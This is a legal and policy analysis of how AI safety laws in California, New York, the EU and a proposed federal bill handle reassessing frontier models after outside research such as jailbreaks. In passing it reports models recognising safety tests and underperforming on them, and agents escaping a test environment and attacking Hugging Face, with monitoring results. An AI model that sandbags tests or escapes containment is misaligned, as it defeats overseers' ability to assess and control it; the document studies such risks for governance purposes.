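The framework must also cover "revisiting and updating the frontier AI framework, including any criteria that trigger updates". This is the closest either statute comes to a reassessment trigger, but the criteria are for updating the framework, not for reassessing the risk conclusion on a particular model. The word "any" also suggests that a developer may have no criteria to describe. Neither statute names a jailbreak, a third-party evaluation or a scientific paper as a reason to update anything.

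Developers must publish a risk summary for each new or "substantially modified" model, which leaves the same gap because outside research does not modify a model. Each framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. It must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards, but only "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company.

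### The annual review and the 30-day rule

Neither statute specifies what the annual framework review must consider, and a developer must update the framework only "as appropriate". A review that ignored a year of research on jailbreaks would look careless, but an Attorney General would have trouble showing which provision it violated.

A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, whether the change tightens or loosens the framework. It must explain why it added a stricter test in response to a published evaluation, for example, or why it raised its danger threshold after a model exceeded the old one.

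The 30-day rule also applies when a developer drops a commitment. Neither statute prohibits a company from deleting a commitment to reassess its models when outsiders break their safeguards, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Deleting the commitment after a jailbreak is published should not excuse the company from reassessing in response to that jailbreak, because the old framework applied when the finding came out. But researchers often show developers their results before publication, so a company could delete the commitment in the interval and publish its justification a month later.

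SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, rather than developers, to follow the scientific literature. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its recommendations could change who the law covers, but not what covered companies must do when a paper contradicts them.

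### Holding a developer to its own framework

If a developer's framework commits it to reassess a model when an outside finding meets certain criteria, a finding that meets them creates a legal duty to reassess. The Attorney General would have to prove what the developer promised, that the finding met the criteria, and that the developer broke the promise. This is simple if the framework names a measurable result and a deadline, but close to impossible if it commits the company to "consider" new evidence "where appropriate."

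A company's commitment to monitor research can matter as much as its commitment to reassess risk. If it writes in its framework that staff review new jailbreak research every month, and they have not done so since spring, it has broken the framework whether or not the research they missed was material.

A large developer risks a penalty only if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Skipping the annual review isn't on that list, so an Attorney General who wanted to penalise it would probably have to show that the developer's framework promised a yearly review. Most frameworks can be expected to include that promise.

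Under the current California and New York provisions, the Attorney General can recover only civil penalties. A court could therefore fine a developer for breaking a promise to reassess a model, but neither act empowers it to order the reassessment. The 2025 New York bill would have allowed a court to order a developer to comply. Both acts preserve remedies under other laws, so a state might still be able to obtain such an order under one of those.

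### Whether a refuted claim becomes a false statement

Both states prohibit any frontier developer, even one that has promised nothing, from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about its management of that risk. Large developers also must not make such a statement about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were "reasonable under the circumstances".

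Suppose a company publishes a report in January stating that its filters reliably block help with nerve agents. In March, researchers publish a method that defeats the filters nine times out of ten. The company has probably not broken the law by publishing the January report. The statutes prohibit making a false statement, and the exception for reasonable statements is written in the past tense, which suggests that a statement is judged by the circumstances when it was made. If the company had tested its filters properly and believed the results, its January statement still counts as reasonable after the March findings.

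The company is in a much weaker position if it repeats the claim in April, in a blog post or in testimony to legislators, because that is a new statement. The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. An executive who honestly believed the claim because nobody had told her about the March paper acted in good faith, but the company may still fail the test if a reasonable developer would have known about the paper. The statutes in effect apply constructive knowledge here without using the term.

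The hardest case is a claim that stays on the company's website. An Attorney General could argue that a page written in the present tense repeats its claim to everyone who reads it. California's Attorney General could add that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, while New York's amendment has no such requirement. The company could reply that the legislature created a duty to update frameworks but not reports on existing models, and that courts should not use the ban on false statements to add one. This reply has some force for a dated report on tests carried out in January, but very little for an undated page assuring customers that the safeguards work.

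Whether new research makes a developer's claim false also depends on the kind of claim. "The model cannot meaningfully help an attacker" is proved false as soon as someone shows that it can. A test result such as "The model scored 35% on our test of laboratory planning" remains true after somebody invents a better test, although it can mislead if the developer offers it as evidence that the model is safe.

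New York's amendment is stricter on false statements than the bill it replaced, which banned only knowing falsehoods in or about documents the Act required. However, the amendment dropped the bill's express mention of omissions. Both states ban false statements by all frontier developers but set penalties only for large ones, so a smaller company that makes a false statement breaks the law without risking a fine under it.

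The ban on false statements does not require anyone to reassess a model. A company that reads the March paper can comply by withdrawing the claim and saying nothing further. But when it releases its next model, it must publish a summary of its new risk assessment. If the company argues in that assessment that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, it is relying on the old conclusion again and needs a reasonable basis for believing it.

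### Regular summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months by default. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer can specify another reasonable schedule in writing. In New York, they go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, and developers need that office's agreement to use a different schedule.

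The developer must summarise "any assessment" it has made, but the wording does not require a new one each quarter. A summary is still a statement about catastrophic risk, so the ban on false statements applies to it. Suppose a developer assured the state in January that its coding agents would not sabotage the company's systems, based on tests for deceptive behaviour, and researchers showed in February that such agents can recognise those tests. If the developer repeated the assurance in April without further work, it would have difficulty defending the statement as reasonable.

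This route covers only the outside research that bears on a company's use of its own models. That includes findings about deception, sabotage and escape, but little of the work on jailbreaks that help strangers make weapons. The summaries are also exempt from both states' public records laws, so researchers whose work undermines a summary will not know the summary exists.

### Who can enforce the two laws

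Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's Act likewise gives private parties no right to sue. Outside groups can still gather evidence and publish complaints. In 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. Such groups work mainly from published frameworks and reports, which are enough to show that a company's public conduct contradicts its promises. These documents are less useful for showing that a company missed a reassessment, because the monitoring logs and internal notes that would prove it are private.

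Employees can see those records, and SB 53 protects some employees who report violations. If staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the Act, the developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reports a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a safety researcher uses that channel to complain that management has ignored a paper, the directors will normally learn of it within three months, and the company would then find it hard to claim that it did not know. New York's amendment has no equivalent provisions. An earlier print of the New York State Senate's bill protected employees who reported dangers, but the legislature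 removed that protection before passing the bill.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's Attorney General must do the same for employees' disclosures.

New York's law will have two enforcers when it takes effect. The Attorney General, whose AI unit was created in November, will bring cases against developers that break their frameworks or make false statements. DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, will collect the summaries and incident reports and keep a public list of registered developers. Large developers will fund DIGIT in proportionate shares. The department has experience enforcing cybersecurity rules against financial companies.

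Unlike any California agency under SB 53, DIGIT can also adopt rules to implement the Act. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency, and the amendment mentions requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office as one possibility. DIGIT could probably use this power to require developers to report how they responded to a named piece of outside research, which would give them a reason to respond. Its power to require them to reassess a model is more doubtful, because the Act contains no duty to reassess that a rule could implement. From 2028, DIGIT must also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act.

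### Audits in Illinois and a federal bill that reacts to new information

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which provides for independent audits, in the first half of 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* described the bill as the state's response to the California and New York laws. Neither of those laws requires independent audits, though earlier versions of both did. New York's version required an annual audit, and California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis explained the late start as a way to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

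How much an audit helps with outside research depends on what the auditor has to assess. The auditor in California's draft would have assessed whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. That auditor could have found that a company had broken a promise to review new jailbreaks. But a company that had made no such promise could have passed the audit while relying on a conclusion that everyone in the field knew to be wrong.

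The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would adopt much of the state model, including the developer's own criteria for updating its framework, the annual review and the 30-day justification. It would add an annual outside audit of large developers' compliance. It would also direct a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for every subject that a framework must address, and to review those requirements at least once a year. Those subjects include the criteria for updates, so a federal official could require every framework to treat certain kinds of outside evidence as a trigger.

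Stricter rules would apply to very large developers, defined as companies that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $5 billion over the past three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards are *adequate*, with a report at least every six months. If the verifier determined "in light of new information" that an earlier finding of adequacy was no longer valid, it would have to notify the government and the developer within seven days.

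A verifier that reached this view on 10 March would have to report by 17 March. The developer would have seven days from receiving the report to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on it. The developer would have to send both to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report, which would be 7 April if it received the report on 17 March. The EU Code allows a "reasonable" time for a whole reassessment, without setting a number of days.

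The federal deadline would run from when the verifier reached its conclusion, not when the research appeared. A verifier that worked slowly or didn't look for new research could therefore delay the process, particularly since the developer chooses and pays it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to explain, when they apply for a licence, how their methods will keep pace with technology, and by allowing the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods have become obsolete. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to monitor a significant change in risk. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately, and courts could order a developer to comply.

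None of this is certain to become law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote possible in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the bill passes, it may displace the state laws. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, summarises it as overriding state rules on developers' risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

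### Whether developers should write their own triggers

Letting developers write their own triggers was part of a deliberate political choice in California. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts. SB 53 was meant to implement their report. A California Legislature analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A later Assembly analysis listed Anthropic as a supporter, two industry groups as opposed, and three others as opposed unless the bill was amended.

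A good argument for this flexibility is that a legislature cannot know which findings will matter in two years, and a statutory list would soon include tests that no longer measure anything useful. Developers also know whether their conclusions rest on filters or on the model's lack of knowledge, and only a trigger written for the particular case can reflect that difference. Publishing the frameworks puts pressure on developers with weaker ones, since anyone can compare them and ask about the differences.

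Critics object that the laws let developers set the standard by which the state judges them. Suppose one company promises to reassess within 30 days whenever an outside jailbreak defeats its filters on more than half of a set of weapons questions, and a competitor promises to review its framework "as appropriate". A jailbreak then defeats both companies' filters. If the first company takes 37 days to reassess, it has violated its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second can do nothing without breaking its promise. A lawyer advising either company would recommend the vaguer wording because it lowers the risk of a penalty.

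There are strong reasons to let developers choose their own triggers, but much weaker reasons to let them have none. Deleting the word "any" from both statutes would require every large developer to name its criteria while still letting it choose them. Requiring at least one criterion to concern evidence from outside the company would go a little further. New York's office might try to do the same by rule, though a developer could object that the office was rewriting the Act.

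## How to tell what the state of the art and industry best practice are

Developers may write their own triggers, but the EU Code and the US state laws also measure developers, to differing degrees, against what others in the field do. The Code refers to "best practice" and the "state of the art", and the state laws refer to "industry consensus best practices". These phrases determine how soon a new technique stops being optional.

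### Best practice, state of the art and "appropriate"

The European Commission's glossary defines best practice as what providers accept as best at a given time, which may differ from what they do. If researchers from five companies sign a paper recommending that outside testers receive a model without its filters, they have partly accepted that practice as best, even if only two of the companies follow it.

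The state of the art is the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. It does not depend on the companies' agreement, so a university or a government institute can advance it. The glossary does not specify how new or well tested a method must be to count. However, it requires evaluations to be reproducible and externally valid, so a method that nobody outside the original team has managed to repeat is a weak candidate.

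Many of the Code's duties set a third standard, that measures be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. An appropriate measure can be a best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Frameworks, evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must meet the stricter standard of being at least state of the art, while safeguards and monitoring after release need only be appropriate.

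The recitals narrow this difference. Appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A simple test may be enough for a model that can barely write working code, but not for one just below the dangerous tier for hacking. The recitals also allow a provider to use its own method if it can show that the method achieves equal or better safety more efficiently.

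A safeguard can therefore be best practice without being appropriate. Suppose every provider uses the same kind of filter and accepts it as the best available, and then someone publishes a jailbreak that reliably bypasses it. The filter is still best practice until providers accept something better. But the Code requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against jailbreaking, so a provider that needs the filter to keep its risk acceptable can no longer justify it on the grounds that its competitors use it too.

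### "Industry consensus" in California and New York

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act defines the industry consensus that a large developer's framework must address. A court would have to decide whether the "industry" includes only developers or also independent evaluators and security firms, and how many of them must agree to make a consensus.

In their findings, as printed by CalMatters and the New York State Senate (2026), both legislatures state that the major developers have already established publishing a framework as "an industry best practice", and that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. The legislators apparently thought that a practice could be established even though some companies followed it badly. Federal policy on technical standards similarly defines consensus as general, but not necessarily unanimous, agreement.

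SB 53 sets no minimum for a developer's commitments, so the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting. This could turn the better industry commitments into minimum requirements.

### The German ladder and the Kalkar decision

German safety law has dealt with the same problem for decades, using three standards of increasing strictness. The "generally accepted rules of technology" are methods that most practitioners accept and have proved in use. The "state of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) covers advanced methods that appear certain to work in practice, even if most practitioners have not adopted them. The "state of science and technology" requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary.

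The Federal Constitutional Court compared the three in its 1978 Kalkar decision about a licence for a fast breeder reactor. According to Quimbee's case brief *Kalkar Case I*, a farm owner had challenged the licence. The Atomic Energy Act required "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", and the court had to decide whether parliament could leave the requirement so open-ended.

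The court upheld the wording, reasoning that each phrase has a drawback. An authority can establish the generally accepted rules by finding out what most practitioners think, but those rules always lag behind new developments. The state of the art keeps up better, but the authority has to take sides when engineers disagree. Under the "state of science and technology" standard, an applicant that cannot build a necessary precaution does not get a licence, even if nobody else could build it either. The court thought fixing the details in statute would hold back both technology and the protection of the public.

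Suppose researchers show that models can recognise safety tests and underperform on them, and one laboratory develops a reliable way to detect this. Under the generally accepted rules, developers would not have to use the detection method until most testers had adopted it. Under the German state of the art standard, they would have to use it once it had been shown to work. Under the state of science and technology standard, the finding alone might be enough to stop a release, even if no detection method existed.

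The Code's "best practice" resembles the German standard of "generally accepted rules". Its "state of the art" goes somewhat further than the German "state of the art" because it includes the forefront of research as well as technology. The Code's counterpart to the strictest German requirement is its rule that a Signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. This rule makes no exception for risks that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

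The court also accepted that no law can exclude every conceivable harm, and that citizens have to live with risks too remote for practical reason to take into account. In a lecture on technical safety law, however, Marburger (1981) explained that the greater the potential damage, the less probable it needs to be before the law demands action, so that in exceptional cases a remote possibility is enough. By the same reasoning, a developer should act on weaker evidence about a jailbreak that helps with pathogens than about one that produces insults.

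When scientists disagree, someone still has to decide who is right. Relying on the Kalkar decision, Germany's Federal Administrative Court held in 1985 that judges should not replace the executive's evaluation of a scientific dispute with their own. The ruling is quoted in a court filing published by IPPNW, an anti-nuclear doctors' organisation. The AI Office could come to play the executive's role in Europe. In California, the Attorney General has to sue, and the court would have to weigh the experts' evidence itself.

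Under Kalkar, the constitution may oblige parliament to examine whether its decision can stand if developments it could not foresee seriously call the basis of that decision into question. The duty falls on a legislature rather than a company, but the reasoning is very close to that of Measure 7.6.

### Whether companies can hold the standard down

If best practice means whatever providers accept, they can keep the standard low by accepting little. For example, if no developer lets outsiders test an unfiltered model, a developer can refuse that access without falling short of industry practice. The Code limits this problem by also requiring the state of the art, which outsiders can advance, but the state laws have no such second requirement.

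The best-known court ruling on whether following industry custom is enough is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a US federal appeals court in 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Judge Learned Hand found that only one tug line supplied its crews with radios, so the owner had followed the custom of the trade. He held the owner liable anyway. Custom is usually good evidence of reasonable care, he wrote, but a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts have the final say on what care requires.

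Defenders of custom argue that a company can find out in advance what its competitors do, but cannot know what a judge will think reasonable years later, after an accident has made the missing precaution look obvious. They add that practitioners understand the costs and side effects of a precaution better than a court does. American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customs of their profession partly for this reason.

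The Hooper case itself weakens the argument from predictability. The trial judge had found, on the same evidence, that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs, so two courts disagreed about what the custom was. Custom would be even harder to establish in AI, where companies keep many of their testing methods secret. The argument from expertise also has a limit. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who defends custom, acknowledged in 1992 that it deserves most deference between parties who deal with each other by contract, because customers can refuse bad terms. That reasoning does not extend to the victims of a biological attack, who have no contract with the developer whose model helped the attacker.

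Hand relied on the fact that radios were cheap, reliable and already on sale, so his ruling does not oblige anyone to adopt every new preprint. The nearest equivalent for a developer is a published set of test prompts that it could run in an afternoon. The ruling concerned negligence, so an Attorney General could not use it to add duties to SB 53. It could still influence a court deciding whether a safety claim was "reasonable under the circumstances", because under Hand's reasoning a developer could not prove that ignoring a paper was reasonable just by showing that every competitor ignored it too.

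### Where the standard is recorded

European harmonised standards would carry the most legal weight. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider that follows one is presumed to comply, and providers may rely on the Code only until such a standard is published. The joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC initially worked mostly on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Signatories of the Code may also rely on international standards as far as these cover its provisions. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, and a company could meet it while testing its filters only against outdated jailbreaks.

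Government guidance is quicker to write and easier to revise. In the United States it comes mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 and 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, issued drafts on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. Its guidance is voluntary, but a developer would have trouble calling a method obscure once CAISI had recommended it.

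In Europe, the AI Office publishes guidelines and answers to common questions. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, the AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce intended to make the Code's application coherent. If the Taskforce agreed on a testing method, that would be strong evidence of best practice, because its members are the companies whose acceptance matters.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes papers on evaluating and securing advanced models. Its papers are useful evidence of what its members accept, but they do not represent the views of developers outside it.

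Developers' own frameworks are the most detailed public record of industry practice, but they change often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, while the comparative studies published in December 2025 examined version 2.2. Anyone citing a framework as evidence of practice should give its version and date.

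### What comparisons of developers have found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorted the contents of 12 developers' policies into nine elements and quoted the relevant passages. All 12 described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven covered protecting models from theft, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed eliciting a model's full capabilities during tests.

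Seven out of 12 may still be enough to make elicitation a best practice. Only providers of models with systemic risk count under the Code, and the seven included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of the others, such as Cohere and Naver, may not have such a model. The 12 also leave out relevant companies. Mistral had not published a framework at the time despite promising to, and DeepSeek had not promised one.

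METR recorded whether a policy contained an element. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored how well the same 12 companies' documents dealt with each subject, using 65 weighted criteria they developed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions, a second scored governance, the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

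Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get by adopting the best provision any of the 12 had on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
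| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling partly avoids the circularity problem, because a company cannot easily call a commitment impossible if a competitor has made it. But the ceiling does not define best practice. According to the study, its "leading practices" are the highest-scoring provisions, and one company may be alone in adopting them. The ceiling is also low on some subjects. Every company scored 10% or less on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. There is too little industry practice on these subjects to hold a company to, so a regulator would have to rely on outside research.

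The study found signs that standards can fall. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

The scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The method also cannot show whether a threshold is set at a sensible level. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42.

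### Showing that the standard has moved

Neither the Code nor the state laws set a test for when a new technique has become the standard, but it would help a lot to know who uses the technique, whether anyone has reproduced it, and whether an official body cites it.

Evidence that developers use a technique comes from joint papers, evaluators' accounts of their work, and the reports that developers publish with new models. It helps to distinguish a company that tried a technique once from one that bases release decisions on it. The AI Office receives the Model Reports in full, so it can see methods that competitors keep from each other.

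The Code's glossary mentions peer review and successful repetition by independent third parties as evidence that a result can be reproduced. An AI result may be hard to repeat because the developer has since changed or withdrawn the model, so testers need to record the exact version. The developer can often try the technique on its own model within days, which also shows whether it matters for that model's risk conclusion. If the attempt fails, the developer should record how it tried.

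An official citation takes longer to appear than other evidence, so its absence proves little in the first year after publication. Once a technique has been cited, a developer will struggle to say that it had not heard of the technique or thought it unproven. The Code, for example, names a RAND report on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as relevant security guidance.

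As a rough guide, the evidence supports the following conclusions.

| Evidence about a new technique | EU Code | US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| One preprint that nobody has repeated | Probably not yet state of the art, but worth a quick trial | Not an industry consensus |
| Independent teams have reproduced it, and one or two leading developers use it | State of the art | Probably not an industry consensus |
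| Most comparable developers use or endorse it | Best practice, and so the least to expect | Probably an industry consensus |
| Official guidance recommends it | Strong evidence of at least the state of the art | Evidence of consensus if industry helped to write or has adopted the guidance |

Suppose a university group publishes a prompting method in March that raises models' scores on hacking tests by 15 points. By September, two outside laboratories have repeated the result, and one large developer reports using the method before each release. A Signatory testing a new model in October should use the method or something at least as good. By then, it should also have checked whether the result requires it to update the reports on its existing models. A developer subject only to SB 53 could still say that the industry had reached no consensus, unless it had committed to more in its framework.

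Measure 10.1 requires a Signatory to keep track of its reasons for choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer alternative whenever it relies on one to comply with the Code. This covers the method the company chose, but a later dispute will probably be about one it rejected. A useful record therefore also includes the alternatives, the date of the search, the evidence at that time that methods had been used, reproduced and officially cited, and who made the decision. Because the Code defines best practice at a given point in time, recording the date protects a developer from being judged against techniques that did not yet exist.

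The company need not keep these notes in one place. The Code requires it to keep its descriptions of evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, but does not clearly apply that period to the reasons for choosing them. Keeping both for the same time would be sensible, because the company would struggle to defend its use of an old test with only a description of it.

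## How developers plan for and carry out a reassessment

A developer that works out its procedure only after a damaging paper appears will do so under commercial pressure, with the model already on sale. No law prescribes the whole procedure, but the European Commission's Code supplies most of the parts. Put in order, they are:

1. List the premises of the risk conclusion and what would defeat each one.
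2. Assign someone to watch the sources that bear on each premise.
3. Sort each new item.
4. Set the scope of any reassessment and a deadline for it.
5. Rerun the affected parts.
6. Decide whether the risk is still acceptable.
7. Record the decision, including any decision not to reassess.

### A register of premises

The Code already requires signatories to name the conditions that would invalidate their justification. A register links each condition to one premise, the evidence for that premise and a member of staff. Much of the content already exists, because a Model Report must also explain the known limitations of the model's safeguards and the company's assumptions about how people will use the model. If the dangerous tier starts at 60% on a test of laboratory planning, part of a register might look like this.

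| Premise | Evidence | What would defeat it | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is well below the dangerous tier | It scored 35%, and the margin is 10 points | A method that adds more than 10 points to this model or a similar one | Head of biology testing |
| The test predicts real behaviour | The score stayed the same when testers disguised the test | Evidence that similar models recognise the test and hold back | Head of evaluation methods |
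| Filters stop hazardous answers | Hired testers needed 40 hours to find each way through | A public method that takes under an hour | Head of safeguards |
| Likely attackers have little money and soon give up | A review of known cases in December | A documented case of such a group getting through | Head of threat intelligence |

Staff should fill in the third column before release, when nobody yet knows which findings will appear. If they cannot think of anything to write there, the premise is probably too vague to support a conclusion. The register should also list every model that relies on each premise. Otherwise, if one filter protects three models, the company may reassess only the one named in the paper.

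### Who watches and who decides

Under the Code, the following division of labour is sufficient. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, with no responsibility for building or selling models, monitors how the company manages those risks and conducts the assessments. Boards and internal auditors check the work of both.

The independent executive is better placed to sort new findings, because every decision to reassess burdens a product head. Product teams still have to take part, since they can often tell within a day whether a technique works on their own model. Whoever sorts the findings also needs computing power to run a quick trial, and the Code lists computing power among the resources that management must provide.

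Staff who track new research should monitor the company's inbox as well as the literature. Under the Code, a company's disclosure procedure may not delay an independent evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in rare cases, such as when publication would itself materially increase the risk. The company may therefore know about a result six weeks before it is published.

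### Four questions for sorting new findings

The questions below are based on the Code's wording. They are not an official test, and the AI Office could disagree with a company that applied them carefully.

1. Which premise does the item bear on? Measure 7.6 concerns the justification in the Model Report, so an item that touches none of its premises normally goes no further. The exception is an item that reveals a danger nobody had considered, which means that the register lacks a premise.
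2. Does it apply to this model and this deployment? The Code's term "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few safeguards. Suppose a paper shows that cheap retraining strips the refusals out of a model that anyone can download. This may matter little to a company that sells only online access, and a great deal to one that lets its customers retrain the model.
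3. How strong is the evidence? The Code asks for "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well short of proof. Its glossary lists some signs of good work, such as large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions. Weak evidence of a grave danger calls for a quick trial.
4. If the item is true, would it change the conclusion after allowing for the safety margin? A finding that uses up only part of the margin may need no more than a dated note. If the conclusion would survive only for different reasons, a Signatory should answer yes, because its justification has failed.

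A finding that gets past all four questions is a reassessment trigger.

Developers can easily misjudge the margin when findings arrive one at a time. Suppose three papers in a year each describe a method that raises comparable models' scores by 4 points. Each gain fits within a 10-point margin, but together they could raise the model's score from 35% to 47%, past the 45% the developer had allowed for. The combined gain may be smaller because the methods may overlap, and a single run using all three would measure it. The register should show how much of the margin is left.

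OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because prompting methods and the software around models keep improving. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A company that does the same with an uncertain outside finding can restrict the model first and finish its tests afterwards.

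### Setting the scope, rerunning and deciding

A reassessment should cover every risk whose estimate relied on the premise now in doubt. If one filter was reducing several risks and it fails, the company should run new safeguard tests and re-estimate each of those risks. The Code sets no fixed number of days, so the company should set its own deadline on the day it triages the finding.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is a reason to screen new findings strictly and rerun only the parts of an assessment that a finding affects.

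In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reached this conclusion through its own testing, but a developer could follow the same sequence after an outside finding.

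A rerun can also cover a single incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about future attacks, because the designers already knew about this one. An incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

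Who approves a reassessment should depend on the argument behind it. If a new jailbreak works on every company's models, a developer might conclude that its own model adds little to the danger. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's scaling policy, normally approve its risk reports. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. The extra approval makes sense because every developer could make the same argument at once.

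The record of a decision can be short. It needs the date the company learned of the item, the answers to the four questions, any trial results, the name of whoever decided, and what would lead the company to reconsider. If the company dismissed a result because nobody had repeated it, that dismissal should lapse once somebody repeats the result.

A Signatory has to keep written records of its dismissals. Some lawyers will worry that these records help a future opponent in court, but a dated note giving sensible reasons is about the best answer a company can have to an accusation that it put other goals ahead of safety. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the Attorney General accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

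### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Google DeepMind and Meta, like the other companies in METR's 2025 comparison, described how they would update their policies, but this does not oblige them to reassess models they have already released. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current documents go further, in different ways.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, because Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful competitors set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises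 people had relied on for important decisions. Under the current version, a finding that refutes a premise normally leads Anthropic to weigh risks against benefits again, but does not automatically trigger a pause.

Unlike the EU Code and the state laws, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, including those that have not changed. However, the policy's triggers for an analysis between reports all concern new and more dangerous models. Each report describes the position on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a paper published just after that date might not be covered until the next report, up to seven months later. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, and as a Signatory of the Code it may have to act sooner.

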